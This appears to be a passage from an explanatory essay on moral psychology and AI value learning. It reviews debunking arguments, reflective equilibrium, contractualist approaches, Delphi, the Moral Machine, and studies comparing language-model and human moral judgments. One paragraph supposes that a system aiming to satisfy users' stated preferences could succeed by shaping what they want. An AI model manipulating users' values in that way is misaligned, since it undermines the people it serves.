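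The last row of the table draws on *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, in which Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) imagine a household robot that steals some candy and is told off. They want the robot to infer, without trying each one, that it should also avoid more harmful acts that people consider similar. In their simulations, a learner repeatedly chose from ten of 50 described actions and received a reward based on people's ratings of how moral its choice was. Learners that judged the similarity of actions more as people do took fewer immoral actions while learning and did better on actions they had not met before. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests that judging correctly how new actions resemble old ones matters more than judging correctly how the old ones resemble each other.

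For trolley cases, such data could show whether people group Ned's act with Frank's, as using a man, or with Denise's, as throwing a switch. This would help a learner generalise as people do, including where people generalise badly.

### Does it matter which account is right?

If the goal is only to copy people's moral verdicts, a developer can ignore whether they come from one mechanism or many, as long as the training data includes verdicts on nearly every kind of case the system will be used on. For example, a system meant to predict what a jury will decide doesn't need to separate the jurors' values from their prejudices.

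Copying people's judgments is less useful when a system has to do better than the people it learned from or act in situations they have never judged. Armstrong and Mindermann give these as reasons for inferring a reward function. There are also more moral cases than anyone can ask about. Ten features with three settings each, such as how many people are at risk and how closely they are related to the agent, make 59,049 combinations. Even a complete set of verdicts wouldn't distinguish Ann from Beth. More data makes a copy more accurate, but a developer who wants to correct people's mistakes still has to say which judgments are mistakes.

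Another objection is that a moral faculty, even if it existed, might produce verdicts that nobody should endorse. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 2005 that people recoil from Frank's act because their ancestors could only hurt each other at close range. Nobody had yet invented a way of killing with a switch, so evolution gave people no such reaction to Denise's. Singer concluded that this difference in feeling has no moral importance. Joshua Greene likewise argues that many non-utilitarian judgments come from automatic emotional alarms, and that this counts in favour of utilitarianism. Philosophers call such arguments debunking arguments, because they explain a belief in a way that is supposed to remove the reason for holding it. This one has roughly three steps:

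1. People condemn Frank's act because of a mechanism that responds to close-range violence.
2. Whether violence happens at close range is morally irrelevant.
3. So their condemnation is no evidence that the act is wrong.

Psychologists can test the first step, but the second is a moral claim that someone who thinks contact matters morally will reject. Even if both steps are right, people might have another reason to condemn Frank, such as that he uses the man as a means.

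Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018), in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, accept that the origin of a judgment can affect whether it is justified. Hardly anyone would trust a verdict that depended only on the race of the person accused, or on whether the judge was fond of her. But they think the psychological process is what matters, and that we learn little from a description of the brain activity alone. Activity in the amygdala, for example, can contribute both to recognising abhorrent behaviour as bad and to hostility toward outsiders. A developer therefore couldn't filter out people's unjustified judgments by discarding those that came from an emotional part of the brain.

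They also warn of circular reasoning. We might test whether a process is reliable by checking whether it produces correct moral judgments, but then we have to know already which judgments are correct. We could start with judgments that everybody accepts, but a process that works well in those easy cases may not be reliable in harder, disputed ones.

Debunking arguments would apply to a single innate moral faculty at least as much as to a mixture of mechanisms. Evolution favours traits that help people leave descendants, and good moral judgment need not be one of them. Discovering a moral faculty would therefore help a value learner describe people's moral outlook, but people would still have to decide whether to act on that outlook. The discovery would be less useful to someone who wants a system to do what is right, and not just what people believe is right.

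The third objection comes from the war dilemmas, in which Guzmán and colleagues found that many people made remarkably consistent compromises. If a person's choices are consistent, a learner can represent them with a single scale of value, even if a dozen mechanisms produced them. Consistency may well matter more for predicting choices than the number of mechanisms. But people can also be consistently wrong. Someone who always counted a foreigner's life as a fifth of a compatriot's could pass the same test perfectly and later be ashamed of valuing lives that way.

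### When the mechanisms disagree

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is the usual proposal for deciding which judgments to keep. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, calls it the standard view of how moral theorists should use intuitions. A person revises her intuitions about cases, the principles that would systematise them and her other beliefs in light of one another until they all fit together. Suppose Beth rejects Frank's act, accepts Denise's and believes that only the number of deaths matters. She can't consistently hold all three views. She might drop her verdict on Frank or come to believe that something besides the number of deaths matters.

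She can also take facts about psychology into account. If she learns that physical contact explains most of her reaction to Frank, she may trust that reaction less. Debunking arguments then have a more modest role, since no discovery about a mechanism has to settle the moral question by itself. Judgments revised in this way are also a better target for a value learner than people's first verdicts.

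But reflective equilibrium alone doesn't determine where a person ends up. Beth, for example, could become consistent in either of two ways. Armstrong and Mindermann list it among the philosophical proposals for finding people's real values, all of which they call "underdefined and disputed". Answers to questions about values can even depend on the order of the questions, so two people with the same starting views might reach different conclusions by considering the cases in different orders. How much this matters is uncertain. Demaree-Cotton has argued that sceptics exaggerate the evidence that irrelevant features of presentation make moral judgment generally unreliable.

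Conflict between psychological mechanisms could make this problem permanent. Cushman and Young (2009), in *The psychology of dilemmas and the philosophy of morality*, review cases in which separate mechanisms produce conflicting answers to a dilemma, and find that long-running disputes among philosophers follow the same lines. They suggest that the key claims of rival moral theories may come from these mechanisms. For example, a utilitarian may be building a theory from the output of one mechanism, and a defender of strict rights from the output of another. *How moral dilemmas illuminate cognitive structure* uses the same idea to explain why some dilemmas seem to persist.

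If this is right, further reflection may not bring a person's judgments into line with one theory, because each theory conflicts with the judgments that one of the mechanisms produces. Cushman and Young suggest several ways to continue moral reasoning when theories conflict. A sensible inference from their work is that a system learning human values should record such a conflict instead of averaging it away, because a person torn between "Frank must save the five" and "Frank must not touch the man" does not believe that shoving him is half permissible.

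An AI system that helps people reflect could also change what they conclude. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a system that only tries to satisfy the preferences people express could succeed by shaping what they want. If a system happened to mention the five victims' children before asking Beth to reconsider Frank's act, it might create the value it was supposed to discover. *Constructive Alignment* also notes that people have preferences at several levels, from momentary wishes to lasting commitments, and that it is unclear which level should have authority.

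### Alternatives to fitting verdicts

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI researchers should stop treating preferences as the basic facts about what people value. A preference is only a ranking of two options. People arrive at it by applying richer ideas, such as honesty, health or beauty, and these ideas explain why they prefer one option to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of how people decide, with three stages:

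1. Evaluate: the person assesses each option separately by each value that applies.
2. Commensurate: the person weighs the values against each other, if she can.
3. Decide: the person chooses in line with whatever ranking results.

In Frank's case, she might assess the shove by how many lives it saves, whether it uses the man and how violent it is. She would then have to decide how much each of these should count. The model also allows for values that she can't compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one nor consider them equally good, but giving each country a single score would imply that she does one or the other.

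This model fits the view that several mechanisms produce moral judgments, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not present it as a theory of moral psychology specifically. The identification problem remains, because different values and different ways of weighing them can lead to the same choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's values, and suggest that language models could learn what words like "helpful" mean from how people use them.

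To separate values from mistakes, they propose assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, which is known as resource rationality. Under this assumption, many apparent biases are reasonable shortcuts, and decisions people make after longer thought are better evidence of what they value. They think this approach may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it makes an assumption about how people think and doesn't just prefer short explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, that biases are efficient solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They objected that it would be extremely difficult to work out in practice and that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

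Resource rationality can also favour some moral views over others. If Greene were right that deliberation favours sacrificing one person to save five, giving more weight to slow decisions would make people's values appear more utilitarian. The evidence for that part of Greene's theory is weak, but a developer would still need to check how the extra weight affected the results.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main proposal is to give AI systems standards that suit their roles and that the people affected would negotiate. They imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a system that writes copyrighted stories. Most might say yes but still agree that copyright holders should have a veto. On this approach, the question about the father and his daughter becomes one about what an ambulance dispatcher and a personal assistant are each supposed to do, which people can discuss openly.

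*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) develops a method based on contractualism, the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. It measures how good an agreement is by multiplying what each party gains from it, compared with having no agreement. Suppose one agreement gives two people gains of 8 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the larger total, 9 against 8, but the second is better by this measure because its product is larger, 16 against 8.

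Real negotiations are slow, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to choose among quicker approximations, such as imagining the negotiation, asking what would happen if everyone did the same, and following a rule. A system should use a more demanding method when the expected improvement in the result outweighs the extra time and effort. For instance, if a town bans noise after 10 p.m. but every affected neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, a system that treats the rule as a stand-in for the neighbours' agreement would allow an exception. Training a system on people's verdicts is also useful as a way of applying precedents, since it is quick and often good enough, but it is not the final standard.

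The proposal has some basis in psychology. *Resource-rational contractualism* presents a theory that people themselves use such shortcuts to approximate the agreements they would reach by talking things through. *Resource-rational moral judgment* varied the stakes in two dilemmas to test whether people and language models choose their methods this way, and reports results consistent with the theory.

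Levine and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when nobody can reach the colleague for permission. In half the cases, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the other half, everyone involved would benefit if the agent broke it. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the second half. Models told to imagine a negotiation got nearly everything right but used the most computation, and models that chose between the two methods fell in between. However, Levine and colleagues decided the right answers using the contractualist standard, so the experiment shows that models can apply contractualism when told to, but it doesn't show that contractualism matches what people value.

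Under contractualism, a system needs to know what each party would gain or lose, but it no longer has to decide whether Beth's aversion to contact is a value or a bias. It would usually have to infer these gains and losses from the parties' choices and statements, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises again. The problem may be easier to manage here, because people disagree less about whether a man wants to stay alive than about whether Frank may shove him.

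Someone also has to decide when the imagined negotiation takes place. Once the man is standing on the footbridge, he has nothing to gain from agreeing to the shove. If all six people had negotiated before they knew where they would be standing, those who cared only about surviving would have agreed to allow the shove, because it would reduce each person's chance of dying from five in six to one in six.

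## AI systems trained on moral judgments

In the late 2010s, researchers began training AI systems on large collections of moral judgments. Even choosing what kind of model to fit requires assuming something about how people reached those judgments.

### The Moral Machine and its voting model

Awad and colleagues, who ran the trolley survey in 42 countries, had built the Moral Machine website mainly to ask about self-driving cars. In the main experiment, published in 2018, a car could not avoid hurting somebody, and visitors chose whom it should spare, such as its passengers or pedestrians. The dilemmas differed in who was at risk and what the car had to do to spare them. Visitors generally preferred to spare humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones.

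Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues then used these answers to build a system that decides such dilemmas by a kind of vote. They fitted a model to each person's choices, averaged the models, and used the result to work out what the group would prefer in a new case.

Models of this sort usually score each option by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. In a common version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to choose one option over the other:

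log(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = score of A − score of B

If A scores half a point more than B, the person chooses A about 62 percent of the time.

This arithmetic is also a theory of moral judgment. It implies that a person's weights stay the same from one case to the next, and that people can trade any feature against any other. An absolute rule, such as Model A's ban on using harm as a means, can therefore enter only as an enormous weight. Averaging also treats moral disagreement as something to settle by compromise, which can give odd results. Suppose six voters in ten follow Model B and subtract 6 lives when a harm is a means, while the other four subtract nothing. The average penalty is 3.6, so Frank's shove scores 5 − 1 − 3.6 = 0.4 and the system permits it, although most of the voters forbid it.

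### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduces Delphi, a system built without a list of features. Delphi takes a situation described in ordinary English and returns a short judgment such as "it's good" or "it's rude". The researchers started with a language model specialised in common-sense questions and trained it on about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank.

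Delphi matched the crowd workers' answers on 92.8 percent of the judgments from this collection that it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Delphi also handled small changes of context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. But the test questions came from the same collection as the training data, so the score is weaker evidence of how well Delphi would judge unfamiliar situations.

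Members of the public sent more than four million queries to an online version of Delphi. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the system is prone to pervasive biases and inconsistencies. The judgments it was trained on came mostly from educated Americans, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so it had little chance to learn where other people would disagree with them.

Jiang and colleagues trace their method to a 1951 paper by Rawls, which they read as a proposal to look for patterns in the moral opinions of many different people. The method only requires verdicts regular enough to learn from, not a moral faculty. They also cite Rawls's later method of reflective equilibrium, which needs "work from both ends", but their system, Delphi, starts only from people's opinions.

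Critics objected that Delphi was supposed to describe what people think, yet its answers read like rulings on what is right. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, found the same problem in several of the 92 papers on morality and language technology that they surveyed. In those papers, researchers said they were studying people's moral views, then used their systems to judge new cases without arguing that those views were correct.

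A journal article on Delphi followed in 2025. According to the summary in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), Delphi outperformed even GPT-4 and generalised to complex situations, but inherited systematic biases and cultural limitations from its data. Even the team behind Delphi, the best-known system trained on moral judgments, does not think judgments alone are enough, and recommended combining such models with systems that state moral theories explicitly, in a form both people and machines can read.

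### Asking the same question twice

A developer who collects each moral judgment only once assumes that people would give the same answer next week. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave some reason to doubt this in 2023, when they found that 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their judgments on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested the assumption with choices more like the ones developers use. They showed people pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney.

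In the larger of the two studies, people answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many elderly dependents they had. Every session repeated six pairs, with the patients and their features in a different order. The 52 people who answered enough questions almost always made the same choice on the three easy pairs. On the three controversial pairs, they went against their own usual choice 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only five people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

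Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and compared what the models predicted for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 73 percent for models of two different people. But the method exaggerates how much people's answers changed between sessions, because models fitted to answers from a perfectly consistent rule agreed on only 89 percent of pairs.

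*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, later study of 404 people by the same research group. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out how people make these choices (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). Half of them did not simply multiply each feature by a weight. They might, for instance, ignore a patient's drinking unless it passed some threshold. Some dropped most of the features to make the decision easier, and others awarded each patient points. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments.

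Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed models to match this account of how people decide more closely. Their models first process each feature with a learned rule, such as a threshold, and then combine the results with a fixed rule. The models predicted people's choices about who should receive a kidney at least as accurately as earlier models did. That is a good reason to use them, but it doesn't show that people decide this way, because several different processes could produce choices that the same model predicts well.

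### Noise or competing mechanisms?

If several mechanisms produce moral judgments, people should waver when the mechanisms disagree, but a single noisy mechanism would also make them waver. Unstable answers therefore don't rule out a single faculty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose weights never change will choose the higher-scoring patient only 86 percent of the time if the lead is 1.8 points, and each patient half the time if the scores are equal.

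Boerstler and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Answers were less stable when a person's scores for the two patients were closer. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds and the rest took 9.1 seconds, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the departures.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability in the larger study was not just random noise, because it was associated with how difficult people found the choice and how many features they used. This is not convincing by itself, since noise affects close choices most. Their better evidence is that models of the same person agreed less when more time had passed between sessions. Random noise would not produce this trend, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

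Some people were apparently changing how they decided. The 147 most stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Another 153 gave unstable answers and kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. They may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been tired or distracted. Keswani and colleagues point out that we cannot determine which from their choices alone.

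The data look like noise on close calls, plus gradual change in some people. They don't rule out competing mechanisms, but they provide no specific evidence for them. If two mechanisms compete, a person should switch between two recognisable patterns, such as caring mostly about years of life gained at some times and mostly about past crimes at others. Researchers could look for such patterns and test whether reminding people of one concern reliably produces the corresponding answers.

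It matters to a developer whether a person's answers vary because of noise or because she has changed her mind. If she gives her usual answer 86 percent of the time and the rest is independent noise, asking her three times and taking the majority would recover that answer about 95 percent of the time. If she has changed her mind, the majority answer may reflect a view she has given up. Close calls reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but her answers to them are also the least reliable. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

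### High correlations and small edits

Researchers have also compared people's verdicts with those of general-purpose language models, which learn about morality less directly than Delphi did. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly in step. Some researchers took this as a sign that language models could stand in for human participants.

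Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to familiar wording. They changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios, sometimes only a single letter, so that the meaning changed a great deal. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave the same scenarios to four language models, including OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini.

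| What the person did | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigned to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to *shave* him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
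| Set traps to kill *rats* | 1.24 | −1.59 |

The four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the edited ones. The edits moved people's ratings by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4. Other researchers had trained a model called Centaur to imitate participants in psychology experiments, but its ratings moved by 1.25 points, hardly more than those of the model it was based on.

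Some of the edited scenarios are bizarre, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people's average ratings of them were less extreme. That alone would lower the correlations, but it can't explain why people's ratings and GPT-4o-mini's were on opposite sides of zero. The models are also old, and a stronger one might well distinguish "rightfully" from "wrongfully". Still, a correlation of 0.99 on familiar scenarios did not show that these models could identify which details mattered.

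A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's and still differ from them, even on familiar scenarios. If a model doubled every human rating, the correlation would still be perfect. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two older OpenAI models with 940 people. The models' ratings were highly correlated with people's but differed clearly in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

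Language models also tended to exaggerate people's preferences on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that several models shared people's broad preferences, such as saving more lives, but seemed to apply them more strictly. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extended the test to 52 models. Larger models came fairly close to human preferences, but updating a model did not reliably bring it closer.

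### Inaction and the word "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harmful omissions to harmful actions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when the greater good conflicted with self-interest. In dilemmas where the greater good conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than people did.

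Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again in a second study with 490 people. They also found that all but one of the models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was phrased, a bias that people did not have. A model with this bias could say "no" both when asked whether Frank should push the man and when asked whether he should refrain. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas.

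In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' verdicts. They concluded that earlier findings about those verdicts did not hold up.

The bias toward "no" and the effect of labels are clearly errors, because how somebody labels an act doesn't make it wrong on any moral view. Omission bias is harder to classify, because many people think killing is worse than letting die. But Abarbanell and Hauser studied rural Maya farmers who saw no such difference, and a model that exaggerates it would give them advice even further from their views than the average American would.

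### Results from 2026

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short cases and give their reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of three human annotators in 88 to 89 percent of cases.

For everyday moral cases, annotators and models chose the reasons for their judgments from ten principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. The overlap between two answers is the number of principles that both cited divided by the number that at least one cited. If one answer cites harm and respect and another cites harm and justice, the overlap is one third. For cases about justice, each answer gave a single reason, so the figure is how often two answers gave the same one.

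| Grounds compared | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles in cases about duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Reason in cases about justice | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that people and models can reach the same verdict on different moral grounds. But people also differed a good deal from one another, and the last column includes weaker models as well as the leading three. The leading models' close resemblance to each other is more striking. Someone who consulted all three would get a narrower range of moral perspectives than from three people. The stated grounds also don't show what produced the verdicts, either in models or in people who are dumbfounded about incest.

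*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared the motives that people and five language models attributed to a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and all five models judged the doctor more favorably for reporting it. People saw the doctor who reported as no more eager to help others than the one who stayed silent, and they suspected more hostility toward colleagues. All five models rated the doctor who reported as more eager to help, by 0.65 to 3.5 points on a six-point scale, and did not consistently rate that doctor as more hostile.

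This could matter a great deal in new cases, because people's judgments often depend on what they think an agent is trying to do. The study also shows that a high correlation can mean little. The smallest model's ratings of the doctor's character correlated at 0.92 with people's ratings across the four versions of the story, even though the model rated staying silent and going to the newspaper almost identically.

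*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that they judged acts more acceptable when positive emotions were induced and less acceptable when negative ones were. This reversed up to 20 percent of verdicts. Models could have learned this from the emotional way people write about morality, without having feelings of their own. The effect was weaker in more capable models. AI companies have released stronger models since these studies, so some of the gaps may have narrowed.

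### Recording more than the verdict

*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) presents UniMoral, a dataset of responses to moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The dilemmas come from Reddit and from a language model that wrote variations on 16 classic dilemmas from psychology. Participants chose between two actions. For 194 of the dilemmas, they also explained their choice and its consequences, and rated how far the choice reflected following rules, doing good for the majority, respecting rights and acting with good character. They also rated the influence of emotion, culture, law and other factors, and filled in questionnaires about their moral and cultural values.

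Such data could help distinguish people like Ann and Beth, who give the same verdicts but hold different values. It might also show that two people who choose differently share most of their values. Kumar and Jurgens tested three language models on the dataset and found that information about a person's values helped, but they concluded that the models still needed more specialised methods.

However, a high rating for "emotion" shows only that a person believes emotion influenced her. Because three people judged each dilemma in each language, the dataset can show broad tendencies, such as the greater weight Spanish speakers gave to the good of the majority, but not how Spanish speakers in general would judge a particular case.

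Even with richer records of old cases, a system must still work out which new cases resemble them, and it can get this wrong. In Schröder and colleagues' edited scenarios, GPT-4o-mini treated freeing guilty prisoners as much the same as freeing innocent ones. The advantage that Wynn and colleagues found for learners with human-like judgments of similarity held for ten aspects of human values, including morality, honesty and fairness. Asking people which acts are alike could therefore prevent some mistakes that collecting more verdicts on familiar acts would not.

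### Better tests

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethical competence of language models between 2020 and 2025, and found that most checked whether models matched human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. A model can pass such a test because it has learned the usual answers, without anything like the process that leads people to them. More demanding tests would do at least four things:

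- Change one detail that matters. A new pair of stories could differ only as Ned's and Oscar's do, in whether the plan needs the victim. The original pair is a poor choice, because models have probably read discussions of it.
- Change details that don't matter, such as the labels on the options or whether "yes" means acting. The verdict should stay the same.
- Go to extremes, such as a thousand lives at stake, where Model A and Model B come apart.
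- Repeat the questions, to people as well as to models.

Asking a person the same question repeatedly shows how accurately a system could predict her answers. If she gives her usual answer to a hard question 86 percent of the time and otherwise varies at random, no system can predict her individual answers to it more accurately than that. Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows whether it reproduces people's disagreement. A model that accepted Ned's act every time would always match the majority on the Moral Sense Test, but its answers would not reflect that nearly half of the visitors disagreed.

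Researchers also need to report when a model declines to answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, the models sometimes replied that as AIs they had no moral preferences, and the researchers repeated the question until the models chose an option. An answer obtained this way may be weak evidence of how the model would behave without repeated questioning.

Even these tests cannot identify the process behind a model's verdicts, but they can rule out many processes that a high correlation cannot.

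### When matching verdicts is enough

Many uses do not require a system to reach its verdicts the way people do. Jiang and colleagues adapted Delphi to detect hate speech and to improve computer-written stories, and a filter that removes cruel passages is useful however it works. We don't usually require people to reason alike either. Two members of a hospital committee can vote for the same policy for different reasons, just as Machidon and colleagues' annotators often had different reasons when they judged the same case.

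Boerstler and colleagues likewise think that asking people once can be adequate if their preferences are clear, or if an average stability of 80 to 90 percent is good enough for the purpose. A system that always gave people's usual answer, without their lapses, could even be more useful than the people it learned from.

This defence is strongest when new cases resemble the tested ones and mistakes are easy to correct. Kidney allocation meets neither condition well, because small differences between patients can matter and surgeons cannot take back a kidney they have transplanted. Boerstler and colleagues argue that policies on such matters should not rest on studies that never check whether people's answers change. Of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.
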